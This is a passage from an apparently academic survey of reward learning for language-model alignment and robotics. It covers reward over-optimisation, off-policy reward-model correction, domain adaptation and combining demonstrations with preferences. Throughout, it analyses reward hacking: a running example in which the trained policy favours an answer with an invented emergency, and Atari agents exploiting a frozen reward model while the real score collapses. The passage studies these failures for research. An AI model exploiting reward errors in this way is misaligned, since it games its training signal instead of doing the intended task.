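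The test on Llama-3-8B used the usual order, SFT and then DPO, and measured more than losses. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with the preferred responses in the preference dataset, and the test also included MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The ratios in the table are passes of SFT to passes of DPO, or the equivalent λ for the joint methods.

| Method | Win rate, 3:1 | Win rate, 2:2 | Win rate, 1:3 | MMLU, 3:1 | MMLU, 2:2 | MMLU, 1:3 |
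|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| Mix | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |

The gains in win rate are large, between 18 and 31 points. The gains on MMLU are small and uneven, and three of the nine joint runs scored below the sequential model. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training on Llama and up to 53% longer on Pythia, while the alternating methods added little or no time. These times exclude the separate runs that estimated the two minima.

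Every method had the same demonstrations and preferences, so extra data cannot explain the win rates. Less forgetting may well explain part of them. However, the joint runs could stop once they reached a target set by an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no stopping rule. Style is another possible cause. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model began "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks", while the joint models gave fuller lists of equipment. Finishing with DPO on the preference dataset's short, conversational answers may have removed the style of the GPT-4-written demonstrations, which a GPT-4 judge is likely to favour. A sequential run with the same stopping rule, or with some demonstrations mixed into its DPO stage, would have helped separate these explanations.

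## Measurements of reward-model error as the policy changes

To find out whether a reward model fails on the outputs of the policy trained against it, an experimenter needs to know how good those outputs are. Having people judge them throughout a training run would cost too much, so most experiments use a reference scorer, a separate reward model whose scores count as the truth. The reference scorer labels the preference pairs, a second reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against this second model. The experimenter can then compare the two models' scores at any point in training.

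### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their reference scorer was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons that it labelled. Most of their policies were 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 models that had been through SFT. They optimised against the learned reward with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned score, leaving the policy unchanged.

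With both methods the learned score kept rising, while the reference score rose at first and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ and fitted the change in reference score, $R$, with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods: $a$ sets the early gain, and $b$ sets how soon it turns into a loss. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$, where it equals $bd$. When $d$ reaches 2.7 times its value at this peak, the policy has lost the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, where it predicted the scores.

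Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline in reference score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy had the same reference score with or without a KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

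Ordinary noise in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of learned score then adds, on average, $\operatorname{Var}(X)/(\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z))$ points of true reward, which may be small but is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

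The initial policy can already produce such outputs. Best-of-n sampling draws every answer from that policy, and the reference score still falls. The reward model fails on answers that the policy rarely produces, and selection makes those answers common.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the reference score. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve.

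More preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reference scorer of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and the best reference score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. They also prove a ceiling for a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $s$:

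$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

The ceiling applies no matter how the reward model uses the comparisons, but it assumes that the developer picks the answers to compare before learning anything about their rewards. Comparisons of a trained policy's answers violate that assumption, because training has already selected those answers for high reward. Demonstrations written to be good also violate it. Both could therefore help where more comparisons between SFT answers would not. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection of preferences to future work. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one.

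### Why accuracy on the training data is not enough

The student's email example shows how a reward model can look accurate and still ruin a policy. Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. As before, the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C, the invented emergency, a 3.

| | SFT policy | Policy trained at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answer C | 1% | 61% |
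| Pairs of different answers that the reward model ranks correctly | 95% | 12% |
| Average true reward | 0.24 | −0.33 |

A developer who tested this reward model on SFT answers would find it excellent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites an analysis of the general case by Fluri and colleagues, which shows that when the distribution shifts, a reward model with a small training error can produce a policy with large regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward).

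Public benchmarks have a similar weakness, because they test reward models on fixed sets of answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the widely used RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, in which the reward model usually has to pick one correct answer out of four. Its scores correlated strongly with success in best-of-n sampling and were a useful but less complete guide to results after PPO. Even a reward model with a high benchmark score could give significantly worse results after RLHF if it and the policy came from different lines of models.

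### Correcting the reward model with old labels

Ackermann and colleagues argue that even unlimited comparisons of SFT answers may not lead to the best policy. Write $L_\pi(\theta)$ for the reward model's expected loss on pairs of answers from policy $\pi$. With unlimited data from the SFT policy $\pi_1$, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. After $i-1$ rounds of optimisation the policy is $\pi_i$, and the best parameters for its answers, $\theta^*$, minimise $L_{\pi_i}$ instead. By definition,

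$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides would be equal if the reward model could represent human preferences exactly. A real network can't, so it makes errors, and training concentrates them where SFT answers are rare. Suppose answers improve with length up to 150 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only learn a straight line relating reward to length. If most SFT answers are shorter than 150 words, the fitted line slopes upwards, and training on more SFT answers only makes the estimate of that slope more precise. Once the policy writes 300-word answers, the line that best fits human preferences over its answers slopes downwards.

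Their remedy, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. A pair counts more if the current policy is more likely to write it:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

The probability of the label cancels because the judge's preference doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers. In the email example, a comparison between A and C would count 68 times, and one between A and B would count 0.17 times. The weighted loss on old data has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on new data, so with enough comparisons the reward model approaches $\theta^*$.

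"Enough" may be a great many. With $N$ comparisons, a largest weight of $W$ and a largest loss of $C_l$, Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta)-L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)\le 4W\,\mathfrak R_N+W C_l\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathfrak R_N$ measures the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as $N$ grows. If the policy has made each token of two 50-token answers 10% more likely, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. Since the bound's second term falls with the square root of $N$, offsetting that weight takes about 190 million times as many comparisons.

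The method worked as intended on a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a plane, the true reward is a wavy surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current choices fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then dropped. When the reward model was retrained with full importance weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

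Ackermann and colleagues tested language models on summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. They sampled about 278,000 pairs of responses from each SFT policy and labelled them with a reference scorer, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines included WPO, a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs the current policy is more likely to write, and RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the policy's answers with machine-made labels. The table gives win rates against the datasets' own responses, as judged by the reference scorer.

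| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | – | – | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| PPO (for 6.9B, the similar GRPO) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
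| Corrected, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

The corrected method beat PPO or GRPO in all six settings, by 3 to 28 points. The lead was largest on Pythia 2.8B, but the PPO baseline there may have been weak, since it also trailed DPO by 17 points and used a β carried over from the smaller model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reference scorer as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The corrected method took modestly longer, at 653 minutes against 549.

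However, these gains are weak evidence for importance weighting. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues used a form of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. This capped each pair's weight at 1.0023, and even a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely kept a weight of about 0.9. In a further test, exponents up to 30 times larger also beat PPO, but the results showed no clear trend as the exponent increased.

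The method makes another change at each stage, moving the KL penalty's reference from the SFT model to the latest policy. Separate runs on Pythia 1B show how much this matters:

| Run | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting only the value network and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving only the reference policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

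Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the three-stage gain, though each row is a single run and the standard deviation across seeds in the main experiment was between 2 and 3 points for PPO and the full method. Some of the remaining gain may come simply from having a second reward model, because a policy that has learned to exploit one model's mistakes may gain less from them under another. A run with a retrained but unweighted reward model would test this, but the ablations don't include one.

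Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse, although the theory calls for retraining it after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the value network, PPO's estimate of expected reward, which is inaccurate for a while after each reset. An algorithm that changes the reward continually, as AIHF does, avoids sudden jumps in the reward, but its value network never has a fixed target.

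### Matching unlabelled data

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that uses unlabelled answers to adapt a reward model to a target domain that has no preference labels. DIAL adds two heads to a language model. The reward head learns from labelled pairs in a source domain, such as English. The critic head estimates the Wasserstein distance (the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another) between the model's internal representations of source and target answers. Training adjusts the language model to shrink that distance.

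The motivation is a bound on the target error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}\le\epsilon_{\text{source}}+\tfrac{K_r}{2}\,W_1(\text{source},\text{target})$$

$K_r$ limits how sharply the learned reward can change between similar answers. A small distance guarantees a small error only if people also rank similar answers similarly in both domains.

With Gemma-2B, DIAL raised average accuracy from 0.621 to 0.661 on transfer from English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese ones, and from 0.671 to 0.703 on transfer from tidied text to real Reddit posts. With ten labelled safety examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it raised accuracy from 0.845 to 0.920. It did less well on transfer from short arguments to long essays, where its rank correlation with the essay scores was 0.556, slightly below the 0.562 of a simpler baseline with an added SFT loss and far below the 0.855 of a model trained on essay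 preferences.

All these targets stay fixed. A developer could instead use a changing policy's answers as the target. But if the policy has started to invent emergencies, training the representations of its answers to look like those of honest SFT answers could erase the difference that the reward model has to detect.

### The IMDb diagnostic

Li and colleagues directly tested whether AIHF reduces the mismatch. The task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT-IMDb, served as the reference scorer. They first trained a policy with PPO against this classifier, saving it every 500 steps. They used the best outputs as demonstrations and the poor and middling ones to form preference pairs.

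Li and colleagues then trained RLHF and AIHF with 1,000 preferences and 1,000 demonstrations. Each final policy answered test-set prompts, and its own reward model scored the answers. They compared the distribution of those scores with that of the classifier's scores. The two distributions nearly coincided for AIHF but matched poorly for RLHF. They conclude that AIHF's reward model evaluates its policy's outputs correctly.

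The distributions can't support that conclusion, because they don't show which answer received which score. If the classifier gives two reviews 0 and 1 and the reward model gives them 1 and 0, the distributions are identical but the ranking is backwards. A poor match can be just as misleading, since adding three points to every learned score would separate the distributions without changing any predicted preference. A better test would draw pairs of answers from the current policy and count how often the two scorers agree on the better one, as Ackermann and colleagues did in their toy problem. Both reward models should also score the same answers, since AIHF's policy may have written reviews that are easier to judge.

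Even a sound measurement would not show why AIHF's reward model did better than RLHF's. AIHF's reward model was trained on 1,000 high-quality demonstrations as well as the preference pairs, which contained only weaker text. RLHF's was trained without the demonstrations. A good final policy writes reviews that resemble the demonstrations, so AIHF's reward model was scoring text closer to its training data. Gao and colleagues also found that reward models became useful at about 2,000 preferences, and this experiment used fewer, though sentiment is probably easier to learn than general helpfulness. A frozen reward model trained to prefer the demonstrations to SFT outputs might have done as well as AIHF's.

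Li and colleagues have some evidence about over-optimisation on the same task. With 3,000 demonstrations and 1,000 to 3,000 preferences, AIHF had a higher reference score than the baselines at almost every KL distance, although it could score lower early in training. This comparison measures the policies directly, but it has the same difference in data.

### Fresh labels, old labels and demonstrations

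The remedies for an outdated reward model differ in the information they add. The table compares their effects on answer C, the invented emergency that the reward model overrates, and answer D, the good answer that includes a draft, which no demonstrator thought of doing.

| Remedy | New human judgements | Effect on C | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels on current answers | Yes | Judges mark it down once it is common | Judges mark it up if the policy writes it |
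| Reweighted old labels | No | Helps only if old pairs include C | Helps only if old pairs include D |
| Demonstrations against current answers | No | Lowers its reward | Lowers its reward too |
| Labels from the reward model itself | No | May raise its reward | Depends on its present score |

Fresh labels cover the answers the trained policy now produces. About two in a hundred random pairs from the SFT policy would compare C with another answer, versus about 48 in a hundred from the trained policy. Reweighting can make the two old comparisons count as much as 48, but they still contain only two judgements, so one careless judgement would have a large effect.

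Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what fresh labels are worth. Suppose a developer splits a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the new labels. At a given distance, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula also implies that $k$ rounds can reach a peak $k$ times as high as one round can. This can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. They extrapolated it from runs with a single reward model and did not test it.

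Demonstrations cost nothing extra once contractors have written them, but they lower the rewards of both C and D until judges compare those answers. None of these experiments compares fresh labels, reweighting and demonstrations on the same task with equal budgets.

Several recent systems update the reward model on the policy's answers without collecting new human judgments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called SAVE. It predicts the average reward for each prompt and treats the policy's answers above that average as good examples and those below it as bad ones, ignoring answers close to the average. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3. Policies trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%, and 33.9% on Arena-Hard, up from 30.2%.

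These modest but consistent gains suggest that a mostly accurate reward model can improve its own scoring. The method has no obvious safeguard against a confident mistake. In the email example, the trained policy's average learned reward is 2.1, so the emergency, which scores 3, counts as a good example and the polite answer, which scores 1, counts as a bad one. The update would therefore make the error worse. RLP-SPG, which takes its preferred answer from the largest group of answers with the same meaning, did worse than PPO in three of the four settings where Ackermann and colleagues tried it.

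*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses a different automatic label. It alternates between improving the policy and retraining the reward model to prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's. These labels make sense while the policy is improving. Past the peak that Gao and colleagues found, newer answers are worse, so the labels would train the reward model to score worse answers higher.

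### When the policy chooses the reward model's data

Updating the reward model and the policy together also shifts the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores shape the policy, which then generates the answers used to train the reward model. Overrated answers become common in the new data and underrated ones disappear, so some errors can build up instead of being corrected.

Fresh labels correct overrating much better than underrating. An overrated answer becomes more common until judges see it. But suppose the reward model scores answer D two points too low, that D made up 5% of the policy's answers, and that all the answers deserve equal scores. At β = 0.5, D's share falls to about 0.1%. A hundred fresh pairs would probably not include D, so judges could not correct its score. Full importance weights would make this worse, because an old comparison involving D would count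 only about a fiftieth as much as before.

AIHF is partly protected because its original preference pairs and demonstrations always stay in the reward model's training data. Answers in neither dataset lack this protection. Keeping some old comparisons at full weight and sampling from earlier policies as well as the current one would protect more of these answers.

Training has been unstable even with a steady supply of new labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a system that alternates between updating the reward model on a simulator's latest choices and updating the policy. Earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. Existing fixes, such as a lower learning rate, reduce performance, but a small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse without doing so. Updating the policy directly from the choices, without an explicit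 reward model, gave some improvement over offline RLHF but was not competitive with using one.

Other designs give the reward model more information about each answer. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model in the same training step, and shows the reward model a reference answer beside the one it scores. This resembles AIHF's use of demonstrations, except that the reward model takes the reference answer as an input when scoring. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates it after each round of policy training. Joint updating in this broad sense is no longer unusual, but these systems differ in their labels, inputs and schedules, so a gain for any of them would not show that AIHF's particular combination of demonstrations and preferences was the cause.

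## Experiments in simulated control and with robots

Video games and physics simulators have built-in scoring rules. An experimenter can hide the rule from the learning algorithm, use it to judge which of two trajectories is better, and then use it to measure exactly how good the policy is. In most language-model experiments, the reference scorer is another trained model, which may be wrong. But simulated judgments don't include the errors people make when they are tired or confused, and they are always based on the same objective as the simulated demonstrations. A few experiments with real people show how much these differences matter.

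### Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with the score blanked out. An expert game tester supplied between three and nine recorded episodes of each game. In most runs a program acted as the judge, comparing clips of 1.7 seconds by the points earned in them. Training went as follows:

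1. Train the policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Let it play, and have the judge label pairs of clips from its games.
3. Fit a reward model to the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, summing the predicted reward over each clip.
4. Train the policy against the reward model for 100,000 steps, label new clips from those games, and update the reward model. Repeat 500 times.

A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 of which were collected before the main loop. The labelled clips covered less than 1% of the agent's play.

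After giving the policy a starting point, the demonstrations stayed in the memory from which the agent learned, and an extra loss kept the estimated value of each demonstrated action above that of the alternatives by a fixed margin. The policy therefore had a joint objective throughout. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. They paired each clip from the imitating policy's first games with a random demonstration clip and automatically labelled the demonstration as preferred, which added 1,000 pairs to a full run. AIHF's demonstration term similarly contrasts demonstrations with a policy's behaviour, but it uses the current policy instead of the first one.

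The table gives average game scores. The last column is for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm trained with demonstrations and the game's real score, which it received at every step.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
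| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Adding preferences to imitation improved the results in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games the smallest budget, about 1,100 labels, was enough. Adding demonstrations to preferences helped greatly in Q*bert and in three games that are hard to explore, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Early in training, almost all of an agent's clips from Montezuma's Revenge score zero, so the judge has little to compare. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

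Demonstrations also took little human time. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The recorded demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of play. They estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score.

In Enduro, imitation held the agents back, because the tester averaged 641 points and every trained agent scored higher. AIHF's demonstration term has the same weakness. When Ibarz and colleagues faded out the imitation loss during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Keeping the loss helped where the tester was far better than the agent and hurt where the tester was worse. For the policy, this comparison is close to a direct test of joint against staged training, although the demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory in both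 cases.

The policy had the demonstrations with or without the automatic labels, so comparing the two conditions tests whether the reward model also benefits from demonstrations. The labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they lowered scores in Breakout because the tester had never used the winning strategy of tunnelling behind the wall. So in most of these games, any benefit from the demonstrations came from showing the policy where to go. The clearest exception is Private Eye, where training on preferences made the agent much worse than plain imitation unless the reward model also learned from the demonstrations.

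### Training against a frozen reward

Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from the most successful full run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with a changing reward, although a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose in those three games while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

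This is strong evidence that a frozen reward can fail, since the real score is known and the same reward model had already produced a good agent. The reward model had apparently become accurate only for the kinds of play the first agent had experienced. A new agent played differently and reached situations that nobody had labelled. The result is also evidence against assuming that a jointly trained reward can train other policies without further updates.

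However, the successful runs received new labels as well as a changing reward. When an agent began to exploit a mistake in the reward, the judge soon saw clips of the exploit and marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind during ordinary training, but lasting ones only after they froze the reward. AIHF collects no new labels, so it would have to close such loopholes with its demonstration term alone. This experiment did not test whether it can.

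### What changed with human judges

In some runs, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning replaced the program that compared clips. Their labels worked about as well as the program's in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Ibarz and colleagues could find out why because the score was known. One cause was that the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs by mistake. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the program's labels, performance hardly fell in most games but did fall in Montezuma's Revenge. The other cause was that the contractors wanted something different from what the game rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball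 than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

A simulated judge can't reveal this second problem, because its preferences are defined by the game's score. But without the score, it would be hard to say that the contractors' reward models had failed at all, since the contractors might have wanted a passive explorer.

### A prior from demonstrations

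Collecting thousands of labels is impractical for a person teaching a robot arm. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method that needs only one demonstration and about a dozen questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extended it.

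DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is a weighted sum of a few known features, $\omega\cdot\Phi(\tau)$. For a robot arm these might be its distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. Only the weights $\omega$ are unknown. Instead of a single best estimate, the method keeps a probability distribution over them, which starts out uniform over all weight vectors of length at most one. The demonstrations turn this into a prior, and each answer to a question then updates it by Bayes' rule:

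$$b(\omega)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\exp\Big(\beta_D\sum_i \omega\cdot\Phi(\tau_i)\Big)}_{\text{demonstrations}}\;\prod_j\underbrace{\sigma\big(\omega\cdot(\Phi(\tau_j^{+})-\Phi(\tau_j^{-}))\big)}_{\text{answers}}$$

Here $\tau_j^{+}$ is the trajectory the person preferred in question $j$ and $\tau_j^{-}$ is the other one. The coefficient $\beta_D$ represents how reliable the demonstrations are. AIHF has no separate coefficient for this.

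The logarithm of this formula is a demonstration term plus a preference term, as in AIHF's upper level, but the demonstration term has only one of the two parts that AIHF's has. A full model of a noisy demonstrator would divide by a sum over every trajectory the person could have produced. In AIHF, that sum produces the second part, which lowers the reward of the policy's own behaviour. Both DemPref papers leave out the sum, so the method never has to sample from a policy.

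The shortcut can give a weight the wrong sign. Suppose one feature is the arm's height above the table, which is never negative. Even a demonstration that keeps the arm very low then shifts the prior towards a positive weight on height, as if the person wanted the arm high. Measuring height relative to a typical movement would correct the sign. More generally, as the number of demonstrations grows, the prior concentrates on the direction of their average features, which may differ from that of the true weights.

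### Choosing the questions

DemPref chooses each question itself. Suppose the demonstrations leave three candidate sets of weights, and a question about two movements would separate them as follows:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the demonstrations | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance of preferring the first movement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Probability if the person prefers the first | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

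Palan and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, an older rule that favors questions whose possible answers are equally likely. The question above scores 0.47 by this rule. A question that shows the same movement twice scores 0.50, the maximum, even though its answer gives no information. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such questions are always among the best by this rule. They replaced volume removal with information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. The question in the table has an information gain of 0.33 bits, and the one that repeats a movement has a gain of zero.

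User studies tested this change. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot, which has a seven-joint arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in mixed order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. These studies compare ways of asking questions and don't measure the value of demonstrations.

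Palan and colleagues did address that value in simulation. They made up true weights for three tasks (driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with the Fetch arm) and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. With one demonstration and 10 questions, the method did as well as it did with no demonstration and 30 questions for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching. Three demonstrations were better than one for landing, and early on for driving. For the Fetch arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of the Fetch demonstrations, which came from a trajectory-optimisation program. The missing sum may also have contributed, since each extra demonstration makes the prior more confident even if it points in the wrong direction.

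### People teaching a robot arm

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach the real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it with two methods, in varying order. One was inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations, which the person gave by steering the arm from a keyboard. The other was DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers used the learned rewards to train policies in simulation, and each person watched the arm carry out both policies on a rearranged table.

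Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use it again (p = 0.02 for each). They did not find it easier to use (p = 0.30), partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Several complained that the arm was hard to steer. The robots trained on demonstrations alone often made no attempt to reach the goal because their reward gave too much weight to avoiding the block, which stood closer in the test than in training. Bıyık and colleagues report the same study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

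Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of data so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user, but real users clearly preferred one of them. The most likely explanation is that real demonstrations are worse than simulated ones, and no experiment with a simulated demonstrator could have shown how much worse. People's demonstrations can also differ from what they want. Both papers cite a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves, so no single reward would fit both their demonstrations and their preferences.

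No group in the study taught the robot with questions alone, so the study shows that preferences add something to demonstrations but doesn't test the reverse. The evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions a person needs to answer still comes from simulation.

Palan and colleagues also proposed a variant that lets people reject their own demonstrations. Every question includes the demonstration as a third option, the person ranks all three, and the top-ranked option replaces the demonstration in the next question. In simulation, this helped most when the demonstration was poor. On the driving task, matching the result of 10 such questions took far more than 25 ordinary ones. The user study did not include this variant. The variant handles cases where a policy finds something better than the demonstrator did, because the person compares the two. AIHF could adapt this by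 asking judges to compare some demonstrations with policy outputs, instead of assuming that the demonstration is better.

### Collecting in order and training in stages

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come before questions. Write $I$ for mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, $D$ for the demonstrations, $q^*$ for the answer to the best question chosen after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ for the answer to a question chosen without them. Then

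$$I(\omega;D,q^*)=I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;q^*\mid D)\;\ge\;I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;\tilde q\mid D)$$

Demonstrations are equally informative whenever they arrive, but having them first helps the algorithm choose better questions. For a single question, asking for demonstrations first is certain to reveal at least as much in total as asking for them afterward. The theorem extends this to a series of questions, but that extension is less secure because DemPref picks each question without planning ahead, and a different series could in principle reveal more in total. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, asking for the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving out the demonstration made a much larger difference.

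This result is about collecting data and doesn't justify training in stages. DemPref collects its data in sequence but, unlike the standard pipeline, fits one reward to all of it. Its belief is a product of one factor for each demonstration and each answer, so once the data exist, the order in which they are used doesn't affect the belief.

DemPref does keep one feature of the staged pipeline. The reward is finished and fixed before policy training begins. The methods so far therefore differ in three separate ways:

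| Method | Demonstrations train the reward | Reward changes during policy training | New labels during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard staged pipeline | No | No | No |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Only with automatic labels | Yes | Yes |
| DemPref | Yes | No | No |
| AIHF | Yes | Yes | No |

If AIHF beats the standard pipeline, either of the first two differences could be responsible. DemPref's success with a fixed reward suggests that the first can be enough when the reward has only a few weights. The frozen rewards that failed on Atari were neural networks that scored images, and such networks can be wrong in far more ways.

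### AIHF on simulated walking robots

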